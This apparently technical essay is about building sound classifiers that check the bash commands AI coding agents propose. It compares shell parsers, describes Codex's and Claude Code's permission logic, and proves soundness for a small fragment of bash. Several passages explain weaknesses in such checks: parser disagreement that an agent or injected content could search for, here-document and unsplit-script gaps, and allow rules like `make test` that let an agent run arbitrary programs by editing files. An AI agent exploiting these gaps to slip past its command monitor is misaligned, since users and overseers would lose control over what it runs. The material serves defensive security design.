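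Most of Morbig's design deals with keywords, which depend on a word's position. Morbig splits the lexer into two parts. The prelexer cuts the text into words, operators and newlines without any information from the parser. The rest of the lexer then decides what each word is by trying it out on the parser, a technique known as speculative parsing. Take this line:

```
for do in a b; do echo $do; done
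```

The lexer passes `for` to the parser as a keyword, and the parser accepts it. The lexer then passes the first `do` as a keyword, but the parser reports a syntax error because a variable name must follow `for`. The lexer goes back to the state before `do` and passes the word as a name instead. After the semicolon, the lexer passes the second `do` as a keyword, and the parser accepts it.

Menhir, the program that generates Morbig's parser from a grammar, makes going back easy. Most generated parsers run until they finish or fail. As Jeannerod and colleagues explain, a Menhir parser can instead take one token at a time and return its new state as a value, leaving the old state unchanged. To go back, the lexer only has to keep the old state.

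Trial and error can also accept lines that the POSIX standard forbids, such as `else echo foo`, an example from Régis-Gianas and Treinen. The parser rejects `else` as a keyword at the start of a command, so the lexer would then treat it as an ordinary word, and the line would become a call to a program named `else`. Morbig therefore checks the parser's state whenever the parser is about to recognise a command name, and rejects the line if the name is a keyword.

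Morbig was designed so that people could check it against the POSIX standard. Jeannerod and colleagues copied the standard's grammar rules directly and needed about 250 lines of OCaml beyond them. They counted about 5,000 lines of C around the grammar in bash, though bash's language is much larger and C needs more lines for the same work. Even so, Régis-Gianas and Treinen answered "Of course NO!" in their 2018 slides to the question of whether they trusted Morbig yet.

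Morbig follows POSIX, which is a drawback for a classifier that guards bash. If a script contains `alias ls=echo` and, on the next line, `ls build`, Morbig replaces `ls` with `echo`. Bash doesn't expand aliases in scripts by default, so it runs `ls`. Morbig also can't account for aliases that come from a start-up file or a sourced file. But when an `alias` command makes the structure uncertain, Morbig reports an error instead of guessing, which is a good policy for a classifier to copy.

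### OSH requires quotes around array keys

In *Parsing Bash is Undecidable*, Chu solves the problem by changing the language. OSH treats unquoted text in an array's brackets as an expression, whatever the kind of array. Only one of the assignments Chu compares behaves differently as a result. If `A` is an associative array and the variable `v` holds `notes`, `A[v]=x` stores `x` under the key `v` in bash but under the key `notes` in OSH. The quoted form `A['v']=x` uses the key `v` in both shells, so people can adapt an existing bash script without losing any features.

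The rule makes parsing reliable only if OSH also runs the script. If a classifier parsed a command by OSH's rules and then passed it to bash, its parse tree would be unambiguous but sometimes wrong.

### Libbash borrows bash's own parser

Sabar's libbash compiles bash as a library and repeatedly calls the function that reads and parses a command until it reaches the end of the file. It copies each syntax tree into Python but does not execute the command, so `alias` and `shopt` have no effect.

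Sabar tested libbash on the 473 scripts in bash's own test suite. The test parses a script into a tree, prints the tree as a new script, parses that script, and checks that the two trees are equal. It succeeded on 433 scripts. Sabar traced 39 of the 40 failures to bash's function for printing commands and one to the parser. A version of the test with a different printing function succeeded on 472.

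The parser bug involves `esac`, the keyword that ends a `case` command:

```
echo $(case esac in (esac) echo hello;; esac)
```

The parenthesis before a pattern is usually optional, but this script needs it because bash would otherwise read the second `esac` as the end of the `case`. The tree that libbash returned lacked the parenthesis. Bash's printing function also drops it, and Sabar suspects that both omissions have the same cause, since bash reformats the text of command substitutions while parsing.

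A round trip like this tests whether the parser and the printer are consistent, so it can't detect a wrong tree that survives printing. It also skips any script that bash's parser rejects, on the assumption that the script is invalid, so it wouldn't reveal a valid script that libbash rejects because `extglob` is off.

Bash's parser leaves words such as `$var` unanalysed, so Sabar made PaSh run `echo` on each word in a subshell just before analysing the command. PaSh can do this because it is already running the script. A classifier would have to analyse the words itself, and the bash function that does this is several thousand lines long.

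### Tree-sitter always returns a tree

Tree-sitter is a library for building parsers, mainly for text editors, though OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses its bash grammar to check commands. The aims listed in Tree-sitter's *Introduction* include being fast enough to parse on every keystroke and giving useful results despite syntax errors. An editor needs both because code is incomplete most of the time someone is typing it.

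When tree-sitter meets an error, it repairs the tree and continues. It may put the text it can't place into an ERROR node, or insert a token that it expected and mark it as missing. Suppose an agent proposes this text:

```
if test -f notes.txt; then
  rm notes.txt
```

If a script leaves out the `fi` that closes an `if`, tree-sitter can supply it and return a complete `if`, whereas Bash reports a syntax error and runs nothing. astro-tools' *Error reporting*, which documents a tool that uses tree-sitter for a different scripting language, notes that a malformed script never causes an exception. The calling program has to look for ERROR and MISSING nodes in the tree. The sample code in Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash* checks the root of the tree for errors immediately after parsing.

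Developers can easily leave this check out. Lightrun reproduces a 2018 discussion about a bash language server, a program that supplies editors with error messages. The server had failed to report some syntax errors. A tree-sitter developer explained that tree-sitter had inserted a zero-length `fi`, and guessed that the server wasn't checking for missing nodes. The server was written in TypeScript, and the TypeScript declarations omitted the method for checking.

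How tree-sitter repairs a tree matters little in an editor. *The Error Corpus*, tree-sitter's note on its error-recovery tests, requires only that most of the tree survive. In a classifier, a repaired tree is a guess about what the text should have been, but bash will run the text as it is. A classifier should therefore treat any error node or missing node as a failure to parse.

bash-ast, a Rust library built on the same grammar and intended partly for permission checks, guards against a related mistake. It returns an error when it meets a kind of node it doesn't recognise. A program that silently skipped such nodes could miss a command inside one of them. But neither check can detect a tree that is free of errors and still differs from the one bash builds.

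### Parsers that assume an answer

The formatter shfmt uses a parser written in Go, called mvdan/sh. In a few places where bash would consult its state or try a second reading, this parser always assumes the same answer, and its documentation lists the consequences:

- It treats an unquoted array subscript as arithmetic. Given `${array[dash-string]}`, shfmt puts spaces around the hyphen, as it would for a subtraction. If the array is associative, this changes the key.
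- It treats `$((` as the start of an arithmetic expression. POSIX requires a shell to try arithmetic first and, if that fails, to read a command substitution that starts with a subshell. Bash therefore accepts `echo $((echo one); (echo two))`, but shfmt rejects it. Trying both readings would complicate the parser and prevent it from processing its input as a stream.
- It treats `declare`, `export` and `let` as keywords, so that it can parse the assignments after them. As a result it doesn't support `declare {a,b}=c`, which bash expands into two assignments.

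A needless syntax error is inconvenient, but the user sees it. The assumption about subscripts is riskier because it can produce a wrong tree with no error.

brush-parser, a bash parser in Rust, leaves some of the assumptions to the program that calls it. The caller can set options for extended patterns, POSIX mode and compatibility with `sh`. By default, extended patterns are on, whereas bash starts with `extglob` off, so the two can disagree about text such as `!(true)`. A caller that knows the shell's settings can avoid this, but one that relies on the defaults may get a tree for a shell with different settings.

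### What parser disagreement does to a classifier

Parser disagreement occurs when the classifier's parser and the real shell give the same text different structures. In an editor, this might put the wrong colour on a few words. The programmer can see the mistake, and it doesn't change what the script does. A classifier makes a decision on the basis of its tree, and then the shell runs the text according to another tree. The damage depends on how the two differ:

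| Classifier's parser | Shell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| reports an error | accepts the text | a needless refusal or review |
| accepts the text | reports an error | the faulty part doesn't run, but earlier lines may have run already |
| accepts the text | accepts it with a different structure | the classifier approves one set of commands and the shell runs another |

A parser can read a command differently from the shell if it follows a different version of bash. A parser for bash 5.2 doesn't support the new form of command substitution in bash 5.3, and one release of shfmt's parser lists 5.2 as the version it follows. The difference can be much larger on a Mac, because Apple ships bash 3.2, which predates associative arrays. The classifier may also parse a command as bash when the user's default shell, zsh, will run it. Global aliases and zsh's quoting options can then change the command's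 structure.

Error recovery causes disagreement whenever the calling program ignores the repairs. Unusual quoting and line breaks cause it because programmers rarely write them, so parser developers rarely test them. The rules can be intricate. Régis-Gianas and Treinen point out that some combinations of backquotes and `$(...)` need a number of backslashes that grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Even a simple rule can matter. The `#` in `ls foo #bar` starts a comment, but the `#` in `ls foo#bar` is part of the argument. A parser that started a comment in the wrong place would discard text that the shell uses.

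A high success rate on ordinary scripts is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. Even if it misjudges only one command in a million, a misbehaving agent, or someone who controls a web page or file that the agent reads, can search for that command.

### How far shells disagree with one another

There isn't even a single correct behaviour for an independent parser to copy. Greenberg and Blatt turned their formal description of the POSIX shell into a working shell, Smoosh, and compared it with seven others. They used the official POSIX test suite, from which they took the 418 tests that don't depend on language and regional settings, and 161 tests of their own, each a short script with its expected output and exit status. The table gives the number of failures:

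| Shell | POSIX suite (418 tests) | Smoosh's suite (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 0 |
| bash 4.4, in POSIX mode | 4 | 30 |
| bash 4.4, in default mode | 8 | 35 |
| dash | 20 | 42 |
| yash, in POSIX mode | 22 | 43 |
| ksh93 | 23 | 41 |
| mksh | 35 | 34 |
| zsh, imitating `sh` | could not run | 52 |
| OSH | could not run | 77 |

The second suite favours Smoosh, and Greenberg and Blatt admit that some of its tests require one particular exit status where the standard allows several. They also found ten bugs in the official suite.

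These are mostly differences in behaviour. Only two of Smoosh's 161 tests are about parsing, so the numbers don't show how often the shells would build different trees. They do show that shells can disagree about what a command does when they agree on its structure:

```
f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done
```

Most of the shells print `hi`, because the `break` in the function doesn't end a loop outside it. In zsh and bash 3.2 it does, so they print nothing. POSIX doesn't specify either behavior.

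*ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) tested more directly which texts a shell accepts, using a program that generates scripts from three grammars. The first produces valid scripts, which the shell should run without a syntax error. The second produces invalid scripts, which the shell should reject. The third takes valid scripts containing nested conditionals and breaks them, for example by removing a `do`, so the shell should reject these too. The program also checks for memory errors, such as reading outside a block of memory.

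Felici and colleagues tested mksh, the default shell on Android. Three 12-hour runs raised 203,460 alerts, and grouping the duplicates left 11 distinct ones. They judged eight to be real faults, and mksh's maintainers confirmed seven of those: five logic errors and two memory errors.

All five logic errors were cases where mksh failed to properly reject an invalid script. For example, it accepted `((3+3`, which never closes its parentheses. The other shells compared (bash, ksh and dash) had none of these faults, so a classifier that used one of their parsers would disagree with mksh about such scripts. However, mksh never reported a syntax error in a valid script.

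The eighth fault was that mksh accepts `shift -0`, although POSIX requires the argument of `shift` to be an unsigned number. The maintainers declined to change this because shells have traditionally allowed it. A parser written strictly from the standard would reject commands like this one that real shells accept. One of the false alarms came from a damaged script that was supposed to be invalid but had turned into `echo fi`, a valid command that prints "fi".

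Felici and colleagues tested the other shells only on scripts that had already raised an alert in mksh, so we can't tell from the study how many faults a similar search would find in bash. The two memory errors also affected bash 5.0, but not 5.2.

### Should the classifier use bash's own parser?

Because shells differ this much, one could check each command with the parser of the same bash that will run it. This would remove most disagreement between parser and shell, including differences between versions and most mistakes about quoting and line breaks. Bugs in bash's parser would also matter less, because a classifier has to predict what bash does, even where that differs from the manual.

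Reusing a shell's parser has drawbacks too, and Greenberg and Blatt list those of the dash parser that Smoosh uses. The parser doesn't support extensions such as `[[`, and it mishandles characters longer than one byte, which caused Smoosh's only failure in the 312 tests of another suite, Modernish. It is also written in C, so a memory error in it could become a security hole. Bash is written in C too, and a classifier has to parse text that may be hostile, so the classifier should run the parser in a separate process with few permissions.

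The bigger problem is shell state, because Bash's parser is written to run inside a shell and reads that shell's settings. Sabar had to write a function that sets up just enough of a shell, largely by trial and error. The function turns on POSIX mode if the environment contains the variable `POSIXLY_CORRECT`, though a comment in the code leaves open whether the user's environment should count at all. If a classifier were built this way, its own environment would affect how it parsed the agent's command, even though the agent's shell might have different settings.

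A classifier can reduce this risk by copying the aliases and options from the agent's shell before each check, or by giving the agent a new shell with known settings every time. The borrowed parser then starts in the right state, but its state becomes wrong when the proposed text reaches a command that changes how bash parses the next line, such as `shopt -s extglob`, because the parser doesn't run that command.

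So bash's parser can replace a home-made grammar, but the classifier still needs a policy like Morbig's for commands that change parsing. It can carry out the simplest of these commands itself, such as an unconditional `alias` with literal text, and stop at the rest. It also has to stop at any command that might make such a change, including `source` on a file it hasn't read or `eval` on a string it can't determine.

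## What soundness requires and which part of bash meets it

A classifier needs a standard for when to rely on its reading of a command. Program analysis provides one, called soundness. An analysis is sound if, under stated assumptions, its description always covers everything the command could do. For bash, the description is a set of argument lists. The assumptions matter as much as the parser because the same text can run different commands from different starting states.

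### A formal definition

Let *t* be the text of a command and *A* the set of starting states that the assumptions allow. A starting state consists of the shell state, the environment variables and the files on disk. Let Run(*t*, *s*) be the set of argument lists that bash could run if it executes *t* from state *s*. The analysis has only *t* to work from, and it returns either a set of argument lists, L(*t*), or the answer "unknown". It is sound if, whenever it returns a set,

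Run(*t*, *s*) ⊆ L(*t*) for every *s* in *A*.

Run(*t*, *s*) includes every command that bash itself carries out or starts, even in a subshell, but not commands that other programs start. In the sendmail clean-up script, it contains the lists for `find` and `xargs`, but not the one that `xargs` builds for `rm`.

For `cd build && make`, a sound analysis can return two lists, `cd build` and `make`. If `build` doesn't exist, bash runs only the first, but the answer is still sound because it may include lists that don't run. An analysis that always returns "unknown" is also sound, but useless. The aim is to return a set of lists for as many commands as possible, and to keep each set as small as possible without leaving out a list that could run.

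In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) ran the command checkers of eight coding agents alongside bash 5.2 and counted a soundness violation whenever a checker allowed a command whose observed effects broke the policy. Each test covers one command in one state, so it can find violations but can't rule them out. Soundness must hold in every allowed state, so establishing it takes a proof.

Little can be proved about a script without assumptions about its environment. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues observe in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that almost any script has a dangerous execution in some pathological environment. Their tool finds bugs, so it can assume that commands normally succeed. A classifier can't take an ordinary environment for granted, but the program that starts the shell can create one.

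### Why allowing takes more than refusing

Suppose a policy labels each argument list as permitted, forbidden or undecided. If every list in L(*t*) is permitted, then so is every list that bash could run, because L(*t*) contains them all. This argument fails if the analysis has missed even one list, so an allow decision depends on soundness.

One forbidden command is enough reason to refuse the whole text. For example, a rule against `rm` rules out `ls src && rm -r build`, whatever the policy on `ls`. The forbidden command may never run, as in `false && rm -r build`, but then the refusal is only an inconvenience. A classifier can therefore refuse text that it can only partly analyze, but it can't allow such text.

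The classifier applies these rules in order:

| What the analysis finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| at least one forbidden list, even if the rest is unknown | refuse |
| a complete set in which every list is permitted | allow |
| anything else | further review |

Existing tools follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny rule applies if it matches any part, including a command inside a substitution or a loop. An allow rule for `npm test` still matches if the command starts with an assignment to a variable that Anthropic considers safe, such as `NODE_ENV=test`, but not if it starts with any other assignment. A deny rule matches regardless of the assignment. When a file path goes through a symbolic link, an allow rule for reading the file has to match both the link and its target, while a deny rule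 only has to match one of them.

A classifier that follows these rules can still go wrong if its set of commands is empty. "Every command in the set is permitted" is true of an empty set, so a parser bug that yields no commands could make the classifier allow anything. A February 2026 change to Codex keeps its rules from receiving an empty list, a case that OpenAI says should rarely if ever happen. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft for its Copilot tools, has the classifier refuse when it can't extract a command name.

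Finding no forbidden command in a script isn't a reason to allow it, either. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program, because the agent could start the program in other ways.

### Assumptions about the starting state

Each assumption is something that the caller, the program that starts bash for the agent, can enforce:

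| Assumption | What could break it | What the caller does |
|---|---|---|
| The parser models the shell that runs the text | `sh`, zsh or another version of bash | starts bash by its full path and checks the version |
| No start-up file has run | `-l`, `-i` or `BASH_ENV` | leaves out both options and removes the variable |
| There are no aliases or functions | start-up files; functions in the environment | avoids both, and starts a new shell for each command |
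| The options are known | `SHELLOPTS`, `BASHOPTS`, `POSIXLY_CORRECT` | removes the variables and sets the options itself |
| `PATH` is fixed | an inherited value; a directory that the agent can write to | sets it to protected directories with absolute paths |
| The text reaches bash unchanged | a wrapper that edits it or passes it through a second shell | passes the checked string as one argument |

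The following command does most of this, with the agent's text in the variable `text`:

```
env -i HOME=/home/ann PATH=/usr/bin:/bin \
  /bin/bash --noprofile --norc -p \
  +O extglob +O expand_aliases -c -- "$text"
```

`env -i` starts bash with only the two variables on the same line in its environment. This removes inherited functions and every variable that could name a start-up file or change an option. GNU's *Invoking Bash* explains that `+O` turns an option off, `-O` turns one on, and long options such as `--norc` must come before the short ones. The `--` ends the options, so bash doesn't read a text that begins with a hyphen as another option.

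The `-p` option adds a second protection. According to GNU, bash run with `-p` doesn't inherit functions and ignores several variables, including `CDPATH` and `GLOBIGNORE`. These two don't affect parsing, but `CDPATH` can make `cd build` go to a `build` in some other directory, and `GLOBIGNORE` removes names from wildcard results.

Some common ways of starting a shell break the assumptions. OpenAI's examples for Codex use `bash -lc`, and the `l` makes bash read the login start-up files even when it isn't interactive. This gives the agent the user's normal `PATH`, which it may need to find the right tools, but the classifier then has to account for what those files do. Bash also reads `~/.bashrc` when it detects that a remote shell service such as `sshd` has started it, and GNU says these services don't generally pass the option that prevents this.

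A fixed `PATH` also has a drawback. Many projects keep their own tools in a directory that the agent can write to, such as `env/bin`. If that directory is in `PATH`, the agent can replace a program that the policy permits. Li's command checker, ShellPlan, accepts a program only if its file is outside the agent's workspace.

### What a persistent session changes

Some systems keep one shell open throughout an agent's work. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, offers this as an option. In its example, the agent runs `cd /data && ls` in one call and `pwd` in the next, and `pwd` prints `/data`. Exported variables also carry over. The paper argues that this matches how people use a terminal, and so the patterns models have learned.

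A classifier's assumptions about the shell's starting state are certain to hold only at the first call. Later calls start in whatever state the earlier commands left, including aliases, functions, options, traps and a changed `PATH`. That state is still known if the analysis covered all the earlier commands and tracked what they changed. But if the classifier returns "unknown" for `. env/bin/activate` and the user approves it by hand, the command changes `PATH` and defines a function, and the classifier's later analysis is based on an outdated state.

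*mini swe agent*, a coding agent whose only tool is bash, runs every command in an independent process. Its developers chose this for stability, but it also resets the shell state before each call. Files persist between calls, so the agent can still run a script it wrote earlier.

### The smallest useful fragment

Given these assumptions, it is fairly easy to define a part of bash that a program can analyse soundly. A text belongs to the smallest useful fragment if it meets four conditions:

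- It consists of simple commands joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. A newline between commands counts as a `;`.
- Every word is literal. It contains ordinary characters and quoted text, and nothing that bash would expand: no variables, substitutions, wildcards, braces or tildes. The simplest version also forbids backslashes outside single quotes.
- There are no assignments, redirections, comments or keywords.
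- Each command name refers either to a program or to one of a few builtins that the analysis knows to be simple, such as `cd`, `echo` and `pwd`.

The last condition is easy to forget because `eval 'rm notes.txt'` and `alias ls=rm` contain only literal words. Other builtins can also run text as code or affect later commands. A list of dangerous builtins would probably miss one, so it is better to list the harmless ones and return "unknown" for the rest.

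*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) draws the boundary in a different place. Its gate splits a text at semicolons and newlines, checks each part, and denies the whole text if any part is denied. For a pipeline, a subshell or a command substitution, it reports that it can't decide. Leaving out pipelines is sound, but it excludes much ordinary shell use without making the argument lists any more certain.

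### How Codex splits a command

OpenAI's Codex recognises almost the same fragment. Its algorithm takes the list of arguments that would start a shell and either returns the commands inside or gives up:

1. It checks that the list has exactly three items: a shell (bash, zsh or `sh`), the option `-c` or `-lc`, and the script.
2. It parses the script with tree-sitter's bash grammar and gives up if the tree contains an error.
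3. It visits every node of the tree and gives up if it finds a kind of node or a punctuation mark that isn't on its lists.
4. It collects the `command` nodes and sorts them by their position in the text.
5. For each command, it extracts the words and removes the quotes. It gives up if the command name isn't a plain unquoted word, or if a double-quoted string contains anything besides text.

Eleven kinds of node are on the list for step 3:

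| Permitted node | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `program` | the whole script |
| `list` | commands joined by `&&` or a similar operator |
| `pipeline` | commands joined by a pipe |
| `command` | a simple command |
| `command_name` | its first word |
| `word`, `number` | unquoted text |
| `string`, `string_content` | a double-quoted string and the text in it |
| `raw_string` | a single-quoted string |
| `concatenation` | adjoining pieces that form one word, such as `-g'*.py'` |

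The permitted punctuation consists of the four operators and the two kinds of quotation mark.

The tree for `git add . && echo 'all done' | wc -l` has a `list` node with a `command` on the left and a `pipeline` of two commands on the right. Every node's type is on the allowlist, so Codex gets three argument lists: `git add .`, `echo` with the single argument `all done`, and `wc -l`. It compares each with the user's rules and applies the most restrictive result.

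The algorithm fails closed because the list contains what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If a later version of the grammar adds a node for some new bash feature, Codex stops analyzing scripts that use it until somebody adds the node to the list. Codex then treats the whole script as a single argument list of three items (`bash`, `-lc` and the text) and applies the rules to that list rather than refusing the script outright. Rules that allow `ls` or forbid `rm` don't match such a list.

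OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for this feature, describes nearly the same boundary. It lists redirections, substitutions, variables, wildcards and control flow as features that prevent splitting. The code also does not split commands that use parentheses, comments or `&`, which runs a command in the background. When OpenAI added the four operators to an earlier safety check in July 2025, it gave `ls || (pwd && echo hi)` as an example to support later, but the splitting code still rejects it.

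The documentation and the code differ in two respects. The first is an exception for here-documents, which viyatb-oai (2026) added in February. If a script consists of one command with a here-document, Codex extracts only the command's own words, so `python3 <<'PY'` followed by Python code matches a rule for `python3`. The extracted words are correct, but they leave out the here-document, which contains the program Python will run.

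A list of node kinds can't exclude wildcards by itself, because tree-sitter labels an unquoted `*.tmp` as a `word`, the same as a literal word. A classifier that uses node kinds to find literal words therefore also has to check the characters in each word.

Codex has kept this fragment small. Li found that version 0.171.0, current in November 2026, still splits only plain words joined by the four operators.

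### A proof by induction

For the smallest fragment, the analysis needs only two rules:

```
L(simple command) = { its words, without the quotes }
L(X && Y)         = L(X) ∪ L(Y)
```

The second rule is the same for `||`, `;` and `|`. To prove that this analysis is sound, one shows that it is sound for a single command, and that if it is sound for two texts, it is also sound for the text made by joining them. Every text in the fragment is built from single commands by a finite number of such joins, so the proof covers them all.

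We have to prove more than soundness, because in `X; Y` bash runs `Y` from the state that `X` leaves, and that state must also satisfy the assumptions. We therefore prove that, from any state that satisfies the assumptions, bash runs only lists in L(*t*) and ends in a state that also satisfies them. The current directory may change, since the assumptions don't fix it.

Both halves of the claim hold for **one simple command**. There are no aliases and the first word isn't a keyword, so bash parses the text as a simple command with the words as written. Expansion only removes the quotes. There are no functions, so the command name refers to a program or to one of the listed builtins. A program can't change the state of the shell that started it, and the listed builtins change at most the current directory.

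**Two texts joined by an operator.** For `X; Y`, bash first runs `X`. By assumption, this runs only lists in L(X) and ends in an allowed state. Bash then runs `Y` from that state, adding only lists in L(Y). With `&&` and `||`, bash may skip `Y`, but L(X) ∪ L(Y) still covers what runs. In a pipeline, bash normally runs each side in its own copy of the shell. Both copies start from an allowed state, and neither can change the other.

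The second half of the claim rules out text that changes its own parsing. In general, `X` could define an alias or turn on `extglob` before bash parses a `Y` on the next line. In this fragment it can't, so a parser that reads the whole text in advance builds the same tree as bash, as long as the parser has no relevant bugs.

The proof is about argument lists and doesn't extend to safety in general. OpenAI's July 2025 change uses a similar rule, that two safe expressions joined by a safe operator are safe. Anthropic gives a counterexample. Claude Code treats `cd` and read-only `git` commands as harmless separately, but prompts the user when a command changes to another directory and then runs `git`, because `git` can execute hooks it finds there. The argument lists are the same whether the commands are run separately or together. The classifier's rules must therefore apply to the whole set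 of lists and take the current directory into account.

Li proves a related theorem for ShellPlan, also by induction on the structure of the command. ShellPlan compiles the text into a tree of commands, checks the tree, and then runs the programs itself without passing the text to a shell, so a disagreement between its parser and bash's can't let an unapproved command through. But ShellPlan has to imitate bash correctly, or approved commands will give the wrong results. In 343 comparisons on commands from real agents, its output and exit status matched bash's exactly. In a larger collection of commands, Li found one that behaved differently.

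### Extending the fragment

Greenberg and Blatt's formal description lists the places where the shell expands words: assignments, commands, redirections, the list of a `for` loop, and the subject and patterns of a `case`. To accept more of bash, an analysis needs explicit requirements for the words in each of these places. Five extensions of this kind take fairly little work.

**Redirection to a literal path.** In `ls src > list.txt`, the argument list is `ls src`, which doesn't show that bash creates or empties `list.txt`. The analysis must also report the file, and the classifier needs a rule for it. The path must be literal and, if it is relative, the current directory must be known. Claude Code checks the target as if the agent had written the file directly. It prompts the user when the target contains a wildcard or when it can't determine which directory an earlier `cd` leads to. Bash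 treats some paths under `/dev` specially, so the simplest rule is to accept only `/dev/null` there.

Files can also change between the check and the run. In the mode that permits writing, ShellPlan rechecks the path one directory at a time as it opens the file, in case something has replaced a directory with a link.

**Variables with a constant value.** After `dir=src`, the command `ls "$dir"` has the argument list `ls src`. To work this out, the analysis keeps a table of variables and their values. It can enter a value only if the assignment is certain to run in the current shell, which rules out assignments inside a pipeline or after an `&&` whose left side might fail. It must delete the entry if anything might change the variable. The variable must also have no special meaning to bash or to other programs. For example, Claude Code always asks about commands that set `PATH` or `IFS`, which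 controls word splitting. Each use of the variable must be in double quotes unless its value has no spaces or wildcards.

The proof must then also show that the table agrees with the shell. Jing's gate has no such table and can't carry a value from one statement to the next. Jing lists this among the things the gate can't do at all.

**Loops over a literal list.** Take this loop:

```
for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done
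```

The analysis can replace a `for` loop over a literal list with one copy of the body for each value in the list, and treat the result as an ordinary sequence, provided the body is in the fragment. Nested loops multiply the copies, so a classifier should set a limit and return "unknown" above it. For an `if`, the result is the union of the commands in the condition and both branches, and afterwards the table keeps only the values on which the branches agree. If a `while` loop contains only literal words, every pass runs the same commands, so the analysis has to list them only once, however many times the loop runs.

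**Functions defined in the same text.** A call to such a function runs its body, so the analysis can put the body in place of the call:

```
show() { ls -l "$1"; }
show src
```

Replacing `$1` with `src` turns the body into `ls -l src`. This is sound only if the definition is certain to run before the call and no later definition replaces it. The analysis must examine the body again at each call, because a bash function can read its caller's local variables. If a function calls itself, the analysis should return "unknown", since replacing each call with the body might never end. It must also look up each command name among the functions first, as bash does.

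**Some command substitutions.** In `echo "Built on $(date)"`, the inner command is literal, so the analysis can list it. Its output is unknown before the line runs, but the quotes ensure that `echo` receives exactly one argument, which begins with "Built on". The analysis can therefore return a pattern instead of an exact argument list, and the classifier can allow the line if its policy permits every argument list that fits the pattern.

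This is sound only if the output can't become a command name or an option. An option can change what a program does. For example, `-o` makes `sort` write its result to a file. Fixed text at the start of the argument keeps the output from becoming an option, if that text doesn't begin with a hyphen. So does a preceding `--`, for programs that treat it as the end of the options. The policy must also accept any value in that position, as it might for `echo` but probably not for `rm`.

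Claude Code applies the same idea to wildcards. It runs `wc -l src/*.py` without asking for permission because every option of `wc` is read-only. It asks before running `find` or `sort` with an unquoted wildcard because a filename could look like an option that deletes or writes files.

### How many real commands the fragment covers

Li tested ShellPlan on commands that coding agents had run in 48 recorded sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects. ShellPlan requires a literal command name but accepts variables, wildcards and substitutions in the arguments, which it checks again after expanding them. It approved 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. Codex, which accepts a smaller fragment of bash, approved 73.0% under a comparable policy, so accepting more syntax made little difference on these tasks.

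In 12 sessions with the agent platform OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 read-only steps, because every command began with `cd` into the project directory and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`. Over both sets, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl` accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only steps it didn't approve. The problem with `nl` was a missing policy rule, not syntax. For these agents, tracking the current directory and adding a few more rules would help more than supporting loops or functions.

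People's own commands seem to be more varied. Of 1,523 distinct commands in NL2Bash, a collection that pairs shell commands with English descriptions, ShellPlan approved 434, or 28.5%. Some of the others probably write files, and the policy would reject those even if the analysis were accurate.

### Ten commands and their verdicts

Suppose the shell starts in `/work` under the assumptions above, and the analysis includes the five extensions. The policy permits `cat`, `false`, `ls` and `wc` with any arguments, and writing to files in `/work/logs`. It forbids `rm` and leaves everything else undecided.

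| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -l src && wc -l notes.txt` | allow | The policy permits both lists. |
| `false && rm -r build` | refuse | The set contains `rm -r build`, although it never runs. |
| `ls src > logs/list.txt` | allow | The target is literal, and the policy permits writing there. |
| `dir=src; ls "$dir"` | allow | `dir` has one possible value. |
| `for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done` | allow | The loop gives two lists, both permitted. |
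| `for f in *.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done` | review | The file names are unknown, so the analysis returns "unknown". |
| `show() { ls -l "$1"; }; show src` | allow | The call gives `ls -l src`. |
| `cat "$(cat name.txt)"` | review | The output could be an option, which the extension doesn't cover. |
| `eval "$(cat setup.txt)"; rm -r build` | refuse | The first part is unknown, but the second is forbidden. |
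| `make test` | review | The list is known, but the policy has no rule for it. |

Only the first, second and last commands are in the smallest fragment, and Codex would split only those three. It would treat each of the others as a single call to bash. A rule against `rm` therefore wouldn't match the ninth command, and the outcome would depend on how Codex handles commands without a matching rule. A classifier that also searches the parts it understands can refuse that command at once.

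Two of the three reviews result from limits in the analysis. The policy permits `wc` and `cat` with any arguments, so a classifier that could describe unknown file names and options by a pattern might allow both commands. `make test` would still need review even with a better analysis of bash.

### What a known argument list leaves open

The argument list of `make test` is complete before the command runs, but a reader can infer almost nothing from it about the command's effects. `make` looks up `test` in the project's Makefile and runs the commands it finds there. In *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*, Gregory finds the same pattern in the tools that one company's developers use every day. Test runners execute the project's tests, which can start any program. Code generators run commands from the source files. ESLint, which checks JavaScript for mistakes,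 can load its configuration from a JavaScript file.

Lazarek and colleagues call shell commands fundamentally opaque because different people write them in various languages, often distribute them only in compiled form, and give them many options. An analysis therefore needs a separate specification of what each command does. Writing one is feasible for `ls` or `wc`, whose behaviour depends on their arguments and the files they read, but no fixed specification of `make` can describe what every Makefile will do.

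Li's guarantee about effects covers only the commands that ShellPlan has specifications for, which are 20 core programs and a few `git` subcommands. When Li extended the read-only policy to permit the test runner `pytest`, 44 of the 398 approved commands had effects that a read-only policy prohibits, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. None of the 348 commands that the specifications covered had such effects, apart from `git` updating its own index.

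A rule that allows `make test` allows whatever the Makefile and the tests contain when the command runs. If the agent can also edit those files without approval, it can put any program in them and run it with `make test`, and no analysis of that command's bash text will reveal this.

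## How far program analysis can extend the fragment

Codex's small fragment was enough for most of the read-only steps in Li's main test of coding agents. Scripts saved in files use much more of the language. Heavier program analysis can handle some of what the fragment leaves out, but the existing tools for shell scripts are designed to find bugs, and most give up soundness to do it.

### What Debian's scripts contain

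The 31,484 package scripts that Jeannerod and colleagues parsed with Morbig came from Debian's development version of 29 November 2016. Hardly any of them would belong to the smallest fragment. An `if` appears in 86% of them, and `set`, the builtin that changes shell options, in 97%. Most of those are probably `set -e`, which makes the shell exit when a command fails. An analysis could accept that form and stay sound, because stopping early only removes commands from the list of what runs. The counts for other features are:

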